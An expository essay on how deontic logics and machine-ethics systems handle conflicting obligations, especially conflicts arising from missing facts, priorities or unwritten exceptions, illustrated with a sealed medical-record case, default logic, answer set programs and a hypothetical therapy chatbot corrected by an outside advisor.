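# Conflicting obligations in machine ethics: how deontic logics treat conflicts that come from missing information

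## How an agent comes to be obliged both to act and not to act

Deontic logic is the branch of symbolic logic that studies obligation, prohibition and permission, and what follows from statements about them. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright founded the field in 1951 with a paper that modeled it on the logic of necessity and possibility. Computer scientists later took an interest because a programmer who wants a machine to respect rules has to write them in a form from which the machine can draw conclusions. The rules people live by can conflict. A hospital may require its staff to check a patient's history and also to leave certain histories closed. Such conflicts are a problem for machine ethics, the study of how to build machines that act acceptably, because a program acts on whatever its rules imply, while a person with two incompatible duties usually finds some way to cope.

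Some of these conflicts would remain even if everyone involved knew everything relevant, while others exist only because a fact, a ranking or an exception is missing. A machine that treats both kinds alike may stall when a phone call would resolve the conflict, or search for a missing fact when no fact would resolve it.

### Operators, conditions and detachment

For any act or state of affairs A, O(A) means "it is obligatory that A", F(A) means "it is forbidden that A", and P(A) means "it is permitted that A". One operator is enough to define the others. With ¬ for "not", F(A) is the same as O(¬A), and P(A) is the same as ¬F(A). A normative conflict occurs when O(A) and F(A) both hold for the same agent. The operators behave much like "necessarily" and "possibly", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* points out an important difference. Whatever is necessary is true,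 but O(A) does not imply A, because people often violate obligations.

*Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) uses a broader definition for robots, under which two obligations conflict when the agent cannot fulfil both, even if neither is the negation of the other. Someone who has promised to be at lunch at noon, and whose child starts choking at noon, has such a conflict. This reduces to a conflict in the narrow sense if obligations extend to whatever fulfilling them makes necessary. If going to the hospital rules out lunch, the duty to go then implies a duty to miss lunch, so lunch is both obligatory and forbidden.

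Most real rules have conditions. The notation O(A | B) stands for the conditional norm "A is obligatory if B holds". Detachment is the step from O(A | B) and the truth of B to the unconditional O(A). In 1963 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed why the ordinary "if ... then" arrow of logic is not enough to express conditional norms. In Chisholm's example, Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them. He does not go. These four statements are consistent. But if g stands for "Jones goes" and s for "Jones tells them", we might write the second statement as O(g → s) and the third as ¬g → O(¬s). Then O(s) follows from O(g) and O(g → s), while O(¬s) follows from ¬g and ¬g → O(¬s), so the formalisation produces a conflict that was not in the story.

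Giving both conditionals the same form does not help either, because it makes an informative sentence redundant. O(¬g → ¬s) already follows from O(g), and g → O(s) already follows from ¬g. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes near-universal agreement that an obligation operator plus the ordinary arrow cannot express such conditionals, though logicians still argue over what should replace them. A conflict may therefore come from how somebody wrote the rules in logic, which is worth checking before asking what a machine should do about it.

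### Standard deontic logic

The system that everyone else defines themselves against is standard deontic logic, also known as KD. It adds two axioms and a rule to ordinary propositional logic:

- Axiom K: O(A → B) → (O(A) → O(B)). If an implication is obligatory and its first part is obligatory, so is its second part.
- Axiom D: O(A) → ¬O(¬A). What is obligatory is not also forbidden.
- Necessitation: if A is a theorem, then O(A) is a theorem.

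Two consequences of necessitation and K matter for what follows. The first is closure under logical consequence: if A → B is a theorem, then so is O(A) → O(B). Necessitation gives O(A → B), and K then gives O(A) → O(B). The second is aggregation: O(A) and O(B) together imply O(A ∧ B), where ∧ is "and". Since A → (B → (A ∧ B)) is a tautology, closure gives O(A) → O(B → (A ∧ B)), and by K, the right-hand side implies O(B) → O(A ∧ B).

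In the model behind the axioms, each situation has a set of acceptable worlds, meaning ways things could go in which the agent meets every obligation in force. O(A) is true when A holds in all the acceptable worlds, and P(A) is true when A holds in at least one of them. Axiom D assumes that there is always at least one acceptable world, so every situation has some outcome in which the agent does nothing wrong. If O(A) and O(¬A) were both true, A would have to be both true and false in that world, which is impossible.

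Goble (2009) observes in *Normative Conflicts and The Logic of 'Ought'* that conflicts between obligations seem common, yet standard deontic logic makes them logically impossible. Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues (2013), in *Deontic Logic*, call the name "standard" a misnomer because specialists no longer treat the system as a standard. It is now used mainly as a benchmark.

### Deontic explosion, with and without axiom D

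Suppose an agent has conflicting obligations because she has promised one friend that she will meet Jones and another that she will not. Let A be "she meets Jones", and let B be any statement.

1. O(A) and O(¬A). This is the conflict.
2. O(A) → ¬O(¬A), by axiom D.
3. ¬O(¬A), from steps 1 and 2.
4. Step 3 contradicts step 1. In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, so O(B).

Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus (2012), in *Tolerating Deontic Conflicts by Adaptively Restricting Inheritance*, use the term "deontic explosion" for the inference from one conflict to O(B), for any B. In a logic that allows this inference, an agent that has made two conflicting promises about Jones is also obliged to burn down the post office. Peterson (2020), in *How to Act?*, points out that an artificial agent using such a logic could do anything as soon as its norms conflicted.

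The obvious repair is to delete D, since D is what made the conflict contradictory. Unfortunately there is a derivation that never uses it.

1. O(A) and O(¬A), as before.
2. O(A ∧ ¬A), by aggregation.
3. (A ∧ ¬A) → B is a theorem of classical logic.
4. O(A ∧ ¬A) → O(B), by closure.
5. O(B), from steps 2 and 4.

With D, conflicting obligations make the whole system contradictory, so it implies every statement of fact, including that the post office is open and that it is shut. Deleting D prevents this, but every statement still becomes obligatory. Without D, there can be situations with no acceptable world, and "B holds in every acceptable world" is then trivially true of every B. A machine that acts on its obligations therefore gains very little from deleting D.

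The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Deontic Logic* describes the same problem in another way. Given K and closure, a conflict is equivalent to an obligation to bring about a logical contradiction. Intuitively, these are quite different. The agent can meet Jones, and she can avoid him, so each duty is feasible on its own. She has a duty to do the impossible only once aggregation combines the two duties.

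Restricting aggregation to obligations that are compatible with each other doesn't prevent the explosion either. Logicians call this problem van Fraassen's paradox, and van der Torre and Tan analyse it in detail. From O(A), closure gives O(A ∨ B), where ∨ is "or". Since A ∨ B is compatible with ¬A, the restricted rule lets us combine O(A ∨ B) with O(¬A) to get O((A ∨ B) ∧ ¬A), which implies O(B) for any B.

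This is hard to fix because each step, taken on its own, looks like something a sensible person would infer. Nair's *Consequences of Reasoning with Conflicting Obligations* gives two examples. Smith's country requires him to fight or perform alternative service, and his religion forbids him to fight, so he ought to perform alternative service. Drivers ought to stay under fifty miles per hour, so they ought to stay under a hundred. Nair shows that any logic that validates both patterns of inference also validates explosion, given only two structural properties that he thinks deductive consequence must have: extra premises never cancel a conclusion, and a conclusion can serve as a further premise. So any logic that allows conflicts without explosion must give up or weaken at least one of these plausible patterns or properties.

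Besides stopping the explosion, a machine also has to decide what to do. Kasenberg and Scheutz ask for one mechanism that keeps an inconsistency from spreading and another that chooses how to act. Peterson concedes that an earlier system, which he developed with Piotr Kulicki, has only the first, so the conflict does no damage to the rest of the reasoning but the logic doesn't determine how to act.

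### The sealed-record case

One example will serve throughout. A clinician is about to prescribe a drug that may interact dangerously with something the patient already takes. The answer may be in the patient's medical record, but the record is sealed, and she may open it only if she has clearance. Let

- t be "the clinician is about to prescribe a drug that may interact dangerously",
- r be "she opens the record",
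- c be "consent or an emergency clears access to the record".

Two norms apply to her. O(r | t) obliges her to open the record if she is about to prescribe such a drug, and F(r | ¬c) forbids her to open it if access is not cleared. These norms are stipulated for simplicity and do not paraphrase any country's privacy law. She knows that t is true, but she may or may not know whether c is true.

| Status of c | Duty to open, O(r) | Prohibition on opening, F(r) | Result |
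|---|---|---|---|
| True, and she knows it | In force | Not in force | Only the duty to open |
| False, and she knows it | In force | In force | A conflict that survives full information |
| Unknown | In force | Neither derivable nor ruled out | No conflict follows, unless the system treats unrecorded clearance as absent |

If c is true there is nothing to discuss. The condition of the prohibition fails, so only O(r) detaches.

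If c is false, say because the patient has refused consent and no emergency exists, both conditions hold and both norms detach, so the clinician faces a conflict even though she has all the facts. One could deny the conflict by saying that the duty to open was never meant for uncleared records. This objection raises the general question of whether an obligation that holds under condition B still holds under B together with a further condition C. Straßer (2010), in *An Adaptive Logic Framework for Conditional Obligations and Deontic Dilemmas*, notes that one wants this inference in most cases but that there are important counterexamples. If the sealed record were a counterexample, the hospital would have a badly drafted rule and the clinician would have no conflict. But the case stipulates that the danger from the drug and the duty to check are just as real whether or not the patient consented.

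In the last row, the clinician knows t, so she can detach O(r). She cannot detach F(r), because that requires ¬c, which she doesn't know. She can prove that she faces a conflict if access is not cleared, but not that she actually faces one. Read strictly, her norms and knowledge imply a duty to open the record and no prohibition against it.

Most people would think this too quick, and the formalism arguably leaves out whatever makes a decent clinician hesitate. Adding axiom D produces a stranger result. Suppose the system states detachment as an implication: if F(r | ¬c) is a norm and ¬c is true, then F(r). By D, the duty O(r) implies that F(r) is false. Since the norm F(r | ¬c) is given, ¬c must also be false. It follows that the patient consented or that there is an emergency, simply because the clinician has a duty to look, but a patient's wishes can't be discovered this way. The fault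 lies in D, which rules out conflicts in advance, so that every potential conflict leads to an unsupported conclusion about the facts.

### How a database can produce the conflict

Many computer systems would still report a conflict in the last row because they also assume that anything not recorded as true is false. This is called the closed-world assumption, and it is often sensible. If a railway timetable lists no train at four in the morning, a traveller can conclude that there is none, because the company means the timetable to be complete. But a consent register can be incomplete, because patients sign forms that nobody has scanned yet and emergencies begin before anyone records them.

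Under this assumption, the system in the sealed-record case takes ¬c as true because the database has no entry for c. The steps that follow are valid. The system detaches F(r) from ¬c and F(r | ¬c), and it detaches O(r) from t and O(r | t). These two conclusions conflict, and in standard deontic logic the conflict also leads to explosion.

Haeusler and Rademaker (2018), in *On How Kelsenian Jurisprudence and Intuitionistic Logic help to avoid Contrary-to-Duty paradoxes*, criticize a similar inference in legal databases. If the items in a database are valid laws and negation is classical, then any law outside Brazilian law counts as a law that holds somewhere else. So if Brazilian law does not make a seventeen-year-old liable, merely considering the proposition that he is liable requires there to be a jurisdiction where he is. Their problem concerns the meaning of negation, not missing records,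 but in both cases a system infers a positive claim that nobody has checked from an item's absence from a list.

If the signed consent form is found and c is added to the database, the system no longer has grounds for ¬c, so it withdraws F(r) and the conflict disappears. Deductive logic never retracts a conclusion in this way because it is monotonic, meaning that whatever a set of premises implies is still implied when a new premise is added. Nair argues that monotonicity holds for logical consequence but is open to question for reasoning, since learning something new can be a good reason to retract an earlier conclusion. The closed-world assumption is an example, because under it the system assumes ¬c only until c is added to the database.

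If c is really false, however, both norms still apply no matter what the clinician learns. Someone has to change the situation to remove the conflict, for instance by persuading the patient to consent. Learning that c is true and making c true both clear the record, but in the first case the system had reported a conflict that never existed.

The result also depends on whether the hospital keeps a register of clearances or a register of refusals. Suppose it keeps a register of refusals. Let b mean "access is barred" and write the prohibition as F(r | b). If b has no entry, the closed-world assumption now gives ¬b, so the prohibition does not apply and the machine opens the record. The patient, the clinician and what they don't know are the same in both cases, and neither register has any information about what the patient wants. Yet the register of clearances produces a conflict, while the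 register of refusals produces a clear duty.

### Four things that can be missing

In the sealed-record case as it stands, the system lacks a fact that decides whether a norm applies. Missing facts of this kind are the easiest to handle, at least in theory, because the system can represent the unknown as a question with two possible answers and work out in advance which duties would follow from each.

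An agent that is uncertain about the outcome of an act, by contrast, may know exactly which norms apply and still not know whether the act would comply with them. Kasenberg and Scheutz criticise purely logical approaches for assuming that acts have predictable results. They model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, available actions and, for each action, the probabilities of the possible next states. Their example is a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot in a home where a person wanders at random between rooms and sometimes leaves a mess that may harm anyone who walks in. The robot must not let people get hurt, but its plans can fail because of where the person happens to go. The clinician's norm, as written, avoids this difficulty because it requires her only to open the record, so she complies even if the record contains nothing about medication. If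 the norm were "prevent a dangerous interaction", she could not know beforehand whether opening the record would fulfil it or invade the patient's privacy for nothing.

The missing information may also be a priority. Even if everyone knows that c is false, the clinician might still have an answer if she knew that safety outranks confidentiality, or the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a parent who misses a lunch appointment to save a choking child, where one duty plainly overrides the other, with a person who has made incompatible promises to two friends, where the duties may be on a par. Kasenberg and Scheutz give their robot numerical weights: 1 for keeping the rooms clean, 5 for not talking to people while they are speaking, 200 for avoiding damage to itself and 40,000 for keeping humans from injury. The ordering is reasonable enough, but the designers chose the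 weights, and the robot could not have found them with better sensors. When a priority is missing, somebody may know it and not have told the machine, or nobody may have decided it.

Missing information is hardest to notice when it is an exception that nobody wrote down. Peterson describes an autonomous vehicle whose route goes straight on and whose rules require it to stop at a red light. There has been an accident at the junction, and a police officer signals the vehicle to turn right, so it should turn. But a pedestrian whom the officer has not seen is crossing in its path, so it should stop after all. Each new fact blocks an obligation that would otherwise have detached, and Peterson concludes that no one can list all such facts in advance. The sealed record case may also involve an unwritten exception. Perhaps the hospital has software that can read the record and report only "safe"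 or "unsafe", without showing any of it to a person. The people who wrote F(r | ¬c) had a human reader in mind and might well have exempted such a check if they had thought of it. A machine that applies the rule literally will report a conflict and have no indication that anything is missing. It can flag c as unknown because its language has a symbol for c, but it has no symbol for an exception that nobody thought of.

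In practice, these gaps occur together. The clinician may not know whether c is true and may also not know which norm would prevail if it were false. Learning that c is false could then leave her unsure which norm prevails, and no record can answer that question. The formal literature has been slow to deal with such combinations. In *Reasoning With and About Normative Conflicts*, van Berkel and Straßer (2025) remark that most existing systems do not model how different types of conflict interact. They offer a calculus that handles several types together, including outright dilemmas, clashes between a general rule and a more specific one, and duties that arise only when someone has violated another duty.

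### Prima facie duties

So far "obligatory" has covered two things, as it does in ordinary speech. The British philosopher W. D. Ross separated them in 1930. A prima facie duty is a duty to do something because of some feature of the act, such as keeping a promise or preventing harm, and it settles what to do only if nothing outweighs it. A duty all things considered is what the agent ought to do once she has taken every such feature into account. For Ross, a prima facie duty is real even when it is outweighed, though the phrase "prima facie" suggests a duty that may only seem to exist. The parent who rushes to the hospital really did owe the friend a lunch, which is why the parent should apologize afterwards.

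This distinction makes the middle row of the table look less paradoxical. When c is false, the clinician has a prima facie duty to open the record and a prima facie duty to leave it shut. These duties don't contradict each other, just as a reason for doing something doesn't contradict a reason against it. A logic of prima facie duties therefore should not include axiom D. D is much more plausible for duties all things considered, and the dispute over genuine dilemmas is about whether it always holds for them. Brink (1994), in *Moral conflict and its structure*, is sceptical that such dilemmas exist. Van der Torre and Tan have also built a formal logic for prima facie obligations, in which a more specific obligation can override a more general one.

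The distinction also helps identify what the clinician lacks. If she does not know whether c is true, she does not know which prima facie duties she has, and a machine in her position would need that fact. If she knows that c is false but has no priority between her duties, she knows her prima facie duties but cannot get from them to a duty all things considered. A machine would then need a ranking, or someone with the authority to supply one. Ross offered no general ranking that would settle every case. He thought that people had to judge each case as it came, using the best understanding of it they could reach. This gives a programmer no procedure for the central step, and the most direct way to supply one is to rank the rules beforehand or rewrite them so that they no longer conflict.

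## The view that conflicts should be resolved, by ranking the rules or rewriting them

The most direct way to handle conflicting duties is to rank the rules, so that the stronger one prevails, or to rewrite them so that they no longer conflict. The practical argument for resolving conflicts is that a machine always ends up doing something. If the software in the sealed-record case halts when it detects a conflict, the record stays shut, as the prohibition requires. A designer who leaves the conflict unresolved has therefore favoured privacy without giving a reason.

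Ordinary experience also supports resolution. People with two incompatible duties often know at once which matters more, and the parent of the choking child does not deliberate about lunch. I know of no data on how often such conflicts are evenly balanced, but if few are, a method that handles only duties of unequal weight will cover most of the conflicts a machine meets. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, add that people keep changing their norms. A woman may have told her brother weeks ago not to help her cook, but now ask him to help with the vegetables. A household robot that treated her two remarks as a standing dilemma would be no use to her.

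### Ranking rules as defaults

The American philosopher John Horty worked out the best-known formal version of ranking, most fully in his 2012 book *Reasons as Defaults*. He treats a reason for acting as a default, meaning a rule that supports its conclusion unless something stronger stands against it. Raymond Reiter had introduced default logic in 1980 for reasoning from incomplete knowledge. There, a rule such as "birds fly" supports a conclusion about a particular bird until someone learns that the bird is a penguin. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, build on Horty's system in a design for AI agents, and they describe his theories as having three parts:

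- W, a set of facts.
- D, a set of defaults, each leading from a fact to an action that the fact favours.
- <, a priority order. If δ₁ < δ₂, then δ₂ prevails when the two defaults conflict. The order can be partial, which leaves some pairs of defaults unranked.

The sealed-record case needs two defaults. Under the safety default, t ⇒ r, the risky prescription is a reason to open the record. Under the privacy default, ¬c ⇒ ¬r, the lack of clearance is a reason not to open it.

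We find out what such a theory recommends by choosing some defaults to act on and checking whether the choice is stable. The facts and the conclusions of the chosen defaults together trigger a default if they imply its condition, and they oppose it if they imply the negation of its conclusion. A triggered default defeats a weaker one if the facts do not allow both conclusions to hold. A choice is stable if it contains exactly those defaults that are triggered, unopposed and undefeated. An extension is everything that follows from the facts and the conclusions of a stable choice.

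Suppose the clinician knows t and ¬c, and nobody has ranked the defaults. Choosing neither default is unstable, because the facts trigger both and nothing opposes either. Choosing both is also unstable, because their conclusions contradict each other. Choosing only the safety default is stable, because its conclusion, r, opposes the privacy default. Choosing only the privacy default is likewise stable, so there are two extensions. If safety outranks privacy, the safety default defeats the privacy default and only the extension with r remains, while the opposite ranking leaves only the one with ¬r.

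| Known facts | Ranking | Extensions |
|---|---|---|
| t and ¬c | None | One with r, one with ¬r |
| t and ¬c | Safety above privacy | One, with r |
| t and ¬c | Privacy above safety | One, with ¬r |
| t only | Any | One, with r |

The last row shows a limit of ranking. Even if the hospital has decided that privacy always comes first, the system recommends opening the record when nobody knows whether access is cleared. Only ¬c triggers the privacy default, and a default must be triggered before it can defeat another.

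A cautious programmer can add a third default that assumes ¬c unless the facts imply c. The assumption triggers the privacy default, so the ranking matters again. This third default applies the closed-world assumption to a single fact, so the programmer can decide fact by fact whether a missing entry should count as a denial.

### Two readings of "ought"

When a theory has one extension, the agent ought to do whatever that extension requires. When it has several, the meaning of "ought" is less clear, and Horty sets out two readings. O(A) is true if A belongs to at least one extension on the first reading, and only if A belongs to all of them on the second.

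In the unranked sealed-record case, the "some extension" reading gives both O(r) and O(¬r). This violates axiom D but doesn't cause deontic explosion. No extension contains r ∧ ¬r, so the two duties never combine into a duty to do the impossible. We also can't derive O(b) for an arbitrary b through "or". We can get r ∨ b from r, but to reach b we would have to combine r ∨ b with ¬r, which belongs to the other extension. Aggregation therefore holds within an extension but can fail between extensions.

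This has an attractive consequence for Nair's example of Smith, the religious objector to fighting. The demands of his country and his religion are compatible, so a single extension contains both, and it follows that he ought to perform alternative service. The inference fails only when duties conflict, and those are the cases where it caused trouble.

The "every extension" reading gives neither O(r) nor O(¬r) in the unranked sealed-record case. It keeps aggregation, and it keeps axiom D as long as there is at least one consistent extension. It can also be informative. Suppose someone has promised to have lunch with each of two friends at the same hour in different towns. She meets the first friend in one extension and the second in another. She has no duty to meet either one in particular, but she ought to meet one or the other, because every extension contains the disjunction. The "some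 extension" reading, taken alone, doesn't convey this sensible advice well, because it gives her two duties and she has to work out for herself that fulfilling one is better than staying at home.

For the clinician, however, the disjunction is "open the record or do not open it", which she satisfies whatever she does. The "every extension" reading helps guide action when there is a third option to exclude, but when a conflict is between an act and its omission, it doesn't settle whether to perform the act.

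### A therapy assistant that acquires a priority

Jahn and colleagues show how a machine might come to have a ranking. Their architecture, called GRACE, separates moral reasoning from the rest of an agent's decision-making. The moral module receives observations, works out which defaults they trigger and passes on a list of permitted kinds of action. Their running example is a hypothetical chatbot that provides therapy. It starts with two defaults:

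- δ₁: if a piece of data is private, protect it.
- δ₂: if the patient expresses a wish, follow it.

The designers rank δ₂ above δ₁, so a patient who wants to share something private may do so.

A patient then writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is private, which triggers δ₁. He has expressed no wish, so nothing triggers δ₂. The only permitted kind of action is to protect his location, and since the assistant cannot call for effective help without disclosing it, the assistant does nothing. Because the module contains no duty to prevent harm, no conflict arises, and the assistant is left with a single clear duty that is wrong.

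In GRACE, an outside authority called the Moral Advisor watches for such failures. It may be a person, a committee or a set of agreed principles, and its feedback names the act that was wrong, the kind of action it expected and the reason for expecting it. Here it objects to the assistant's inaction and says that the assistant should have reported the risk because the harm was foreseeable. The module checks whether it already has a default linking foreseeable harm to reporting. It has none, so it adds one:

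- δ₃: if harm is foreseeable, report it.

It also ranks the new default above every default that the criticised case triggered. The case triggered only δ₁, so the order now contains δ₁ < δ₂ and δ₁ < δ₃.

Next the patient sends the same message with a request not to intervene, which triggers all three defaults. Reporting the harm (δ₃) conflicts with protecting his location (δ₁), but δ₃ outranks δ₁, so the module favours reporting. Reporting also conflicts with following his wish (δ₂), and the order does not rank δ₂ against δ₃. The module therefore lists both following the wish and reporting the harm as permitted, and leaves the choice to another part of the agent.

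The wish and the duty to report are unranked because no case has yet involved both. The order would look the same if the advisor had compared them and judged them equal, so the module cannot distinguish a missing comparison from a tie. The difference matters for a machine that is supposed to recognise what information it lacks, since it would make sense to ask the advisor for a missing comparison but pointless to ask again about a tie.

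The example also has an odd side effect. Once δ₃ defeats δ₁, protecting the patient's location is no longer on the list of permitted kinds of action, even if the assistant never acts on δ₃. If the assistant follows the patient's wish and reports nothing, it has no reason left to disclose where he is, but nothing on the list requires it to keep his location private.

Jahn and colleagues present the therapy assistant as an illustration and do not evaluate it. They mention two proof-of-concept implementations but leave it to later work to test how reliably the agent follows its norms, how much performance it loses, and how well it takes advice from real overseers.

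### "False" and "not known to be true" in answer set programming

A programmer can run such theories using answer set programming, in which one writes rules and a solver finds the coherent sets of conclusions they support. These sets, called answer sets, serve as extensions. The language has two kinds of negation: `-c` means that c is known to be false, while `not c` means only that the program cannot establish c. An answer set may contain c, `-c`, or neither, so the language can represent the clinician's ignorance directly.

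Wright, in *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*, uses this language for conflicts in law. Her way of writing defaults carries over to the sealed record if `r` means that the clinician ought to open it and `-r` that she ought not to:

```
t.                  % she is about to prescribe the drug
-c.                 % access is known not to be cleared
r  :- t, not -r.    % open it, unless she ought not to
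-r :- -c, not r.    % leave it shut, unless she ought to open it
```

The solver in effect guesses an answer and checks it. Take the guess {t, -c, r}. The last rule requires that `r` not be established, but the guess contains `r`, so we delete that rule. The third rule requires that `-r` not be established, and the guess does not contain `-r`, so we shorten the rule to `r :- t`. The remaining rules imply t, -c and r, which is what we guessed, so the guess is an answer set. The guess {t, -c, -r} passes the same check with the roles of the two rules reversed, and no other guess passes. As in Horty's system, the conflict yields two sets of conclusions.

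If we delete the fact `-c`, the last rule has no support and {t, r} is the only answer set left. If we then replace `-c` with `not c` in that rule, there are two answer sets again, though no fact has changed. The replacement changes the privacy rule from "if access is known to be barred, leave the record shut" to "unless access is known to be cleared, leave the record shut". A hospital would very likely write its policy in the second style, but a programmer could easily encode it in the first.

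Wright shows how small choices of this sort can go wrong. In her example, taken from the legal theorist Carlos Alchourrón, a minor has intentionally killed someone. One law requires the punishment of killers, and another forbids punishing minors. A programmer might naturally write these as "punish killers unless they are minors" and "do not punish minors unless they are killers". Both exceptions are true of this defendant, so neither rule applies, and the only answer set consists of the facts that the defendant is a killer and a minor. The program reports no conflict and gives no ruling. The conflict appears only if the programmer writes the exceptions as "unless she ought not to be punished" and "unless she ought to be punished" instead.

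To rank duties, answer set programmers can use weak constraints, which attach a cost to an outcome without ruling it out. Let `open` mean that the clinician opens the record:

```
t.  -c.
{open}.                    % she may open it or not
:~ t, not open.  [1@2]     % cost of failing to check
:~ -c, open.     [1@1]     % cost of opening without clearance
```

The number before the @ sign is the penalty and the number after it is the priority level. The solver minimises penalties at the highest level first and considers lower levels only to break ties. Failing to check carries a penalty at level 2, so the solver recommends opening the record. If we swap the levels, it recommends leaving the record closed, and if we put both penalties of 1 on the same level, the two options tie. Ranked defaults produce the same verdicts, but weak constraints also show which duty was overridden. The recommended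 answer has a penalty of 1 at level 1 because the clinician has breached confidentiality, though for a good reason. This fits Ross's view that an overridden duty still has some force.

### Preferring the later instruction

Olson and colleagues rank norms by the order in which a speaker states them. Their calculus derives what the speaker currently believes from her time-stamped statements, relying mainly on two patterns of inheritance. Obligations pass upward to more general acts, so if you must wear a helmet on a bicycle, you must wear head protection. Prohibitions pass downward to more specific acts, so if you may not cook vegetables, you may not cook peppers. Both obligations and prohibitions also carry over to more specific circumstances, such as cycling at night. All of these inferences are defaults that the speaker can defeat with a later contrary statement.

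When the speaker requires an act and later forbids it, or forbids it and later requires it, the later statement overrides the earlier one wherever their circumstances overlap, but the earlier one may still hold elsewhere. Suppose the woman in the kitchen first says that her brother must not cook vegetables and then says that he must help her cook them. Her second remark makes an exception for helping, but he still must not cook peppers on his own. If she makes the remarks in the reverse order, the general prohibition cancels the duty to help. The paper proves twelve theorems of this type, covering different combinations of obligations, prohibitions and optional acts.

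Olson and colleagues also argue against the familiar principle of legal interpretation that a more specific norm prevails over a more general one. If a cook is told "you must cook" and "you may not cook vegetables", the specific prohibition prevails for vegetables, whichever instruction came first. But the two instructions don't conflict, because the cook can obey both by making an omelette. Olson and colleagues conclude that the preference for the specific norm is irrelevant in such cases. The result follows from inheritance alone, provided that one accepts inheritance as a sound way to reason about duties.

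The sealed-record case has no such escape, since both norms concern opening the record. If the hospital issued its safety rule after its privacy rule, the clinician ought to open the record, and if the rules came in the opposite order, she ought not to. This is reasonable for a single person who changes her mind, because her latest word is good evidence of what she now wants. But when rules come from two departments, or from a hospital and a legislature, their dates have very little to do with their importance. Olson and colleagues restrict their results to the norms of one agent or institution and leave merging norms from several for future work. They prove that the calculus picks the later norm in a real conflict, but not that the later norm should take priority.

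### Norms that carry their own exceptions

An alternative to ranking norms is to write into each one the circumstances in which it lapses. Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, give a proof system for such norms. Each step of a derivation carries a list of conditions that the assumptions must imply and a list of constraints, which are statements that the assumptions must not imply. If a derivation follows every rule but doesn't meet these requirements, Piazza and Sabatini call it a "paraproof", and its conclusion doesn't count.

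One of their examples is the rule of etiquette that a person who is served a meal ought not to eat with her fingers, unless the meal is asparagus. From the premise that she has been served a meal, we can prove that she ought not to use her fingers. If we add the premise that the meal is asparagus, the same steps become a paraproof. We can treat the sealed record in the same way. Let m be "only software will read the record", and make m an exception to F(r | ¬c). The prohibition then follows from ¬c alone, but no longer follows when we add m.

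The main theorem is that the calculus proves an act obligatory exactly when the act belongs to at least one extension, which gives Horty's "some extension" reading a complete proof method. Piazza and Sabatini defend that reading by arguing that a more cautious one would discard viable obligations too early. They illustrate it with Euthyphro, the character in Plato who prosecutes his father for murder. If he ought to prosecute his father and ought not to dishonour him, and prosecuting him would dishonour him, the calculus proves each duty separately but not a duty to do both.

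The system also separates defaults about facts from norms. One default may be that Mary, an adult, is employed unless she is a student, and one norm may be that employed people must file a tax return. Learning that Mary is a student removes the assumption that she is employed, and with it the duty to file. The assumption that access is not cleared unless someone has recorded clearance would also be a default about facts, not a norm, though the privacy norm would depend on it.

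Another of their results is that when somebody adds a norm, every old extension is contained in some extension of the enlarged system. So on the "some extension" reading, adding a norm can never cancel an obligation, although learning a new fact can. A hospital that wants its safety rule to override its privacy rule therefore has to amend the privacy rule, because enacting the safety rule in stronger terms would leave the privacy obligation in place.

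Piazza and Sabatini do this when one norm is more specific than another. For example, you ought not to kill a dog, but you ought to kill it if it is savagely attacking a child. They insert the specific norm's condition, the attack, as an exception to the general norm. The calculus of Olson and colleagues would instead let the later norm override the earlier one, because both concern the same act, killing the dog, and differ only in the circumstances. If someone stated the exception first and the general rule afterwards, their calculus would treat the exception as repealed. This seems wrong for a rulebook, since a hospital that restates its general privacy policy every January presumably doesn't mean to abolish its emergency exceptions.

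Pairwise comparison is laborious, however, because a set of a hundred norms contains 4,950 pairs, and someone has to check which of them need an exception. Conditions and exceptions also differ when information is missing. A norm applies only if the assumptions imply all of its conditions and none of its exceptions. Suppose nobody knows whether c, the proposition that there is clearance, is true. The prohibition on opening the record then doesn't apply if ¬c is written as a condition, but it does apply if the prohibition is general and c is written as an exception. So a drafter who moves clearance from one list to the other decides what the clinician should do when she doesn't know, possibly without realising it.

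### Wright's demand for consistent law

Wright agrees that somebody should resolve conflicts, but she disagrees about what a logic should contribute. Immanuel Kant held that a collision of duties is inconceivable. Wright says this is false as a description of actual law. For example, one law may require drivers to stop at stop signs, another may forbid stopping in front of military bases, and a local agency may then put up a stop sign in front of a base. She reads Kant's claim as a requirement on the laws that a state enforces. Lawmakers may create contradictory obligations by accident, but nobody should enforce them in that form.

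Her argument comes from Kant's account of why people need public law. Among moral equals, nobody has to defer to anyone else's private opinion about who has a right to what. Even people with perfect goodwill will disagree about their rights, so they need a public authority to settle the matter. If the law both requires and forbids punishing the minor who killed, it has not settled the matter, and whatever officials do to the minor is wrongful coercion.

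Wright therefore rejects the "every extension" approach for law. In the case of the minor, it yields only that she is a minor and has killed, which leaves her punishment undetermined. Wright also objects to logics that tolerate the conflict. In one such logic, it follows that the court must punish the minor and that it must not. Even if punishment always means incarceration, the logic blocks the conclusion that she ought to be incarcerated, to limit the effects of the conflict. Wright thinks this misses the point of admitting the conflict, which should prompt someone to reason about the law and repair it.

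Wright calls her own approach "credulous", but Piazza and Sabatini use the word differently. Their credulous reasoner accepts whatever belongs to at least one extension, and so can end up with two opposing duties. Wright's credulous reasoner chooses exactly one extension and draws conclusions only from it. On her account, if the court decides that the minor ought to be punished, the duty to incarcerate the minor follows; otherwise, that duty does not arise.

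To show the court its options, Wright attaches a placeholder qualification to each rule. The solver then finds three consistent outcomes for the minor:

- a qualification applies to the rule on killers, and she ought not to be punished;
- a qualification applies to the rule on minors, and she ought to be punished;
- qualifications apply to both rules, and nothing follows about punishment.

Requiring every answer set to contain a ruling removes the last outcome. A legitimate authority must select one of the others, and its choice must have some justification in existing laws, orders or judgments. It may then exempt minors from the rule on killers, exempt killers from the rule on minors, or state an explicit priority. Wright therefore does not object to ranking the rules, provided the ranking is public and authoritative.

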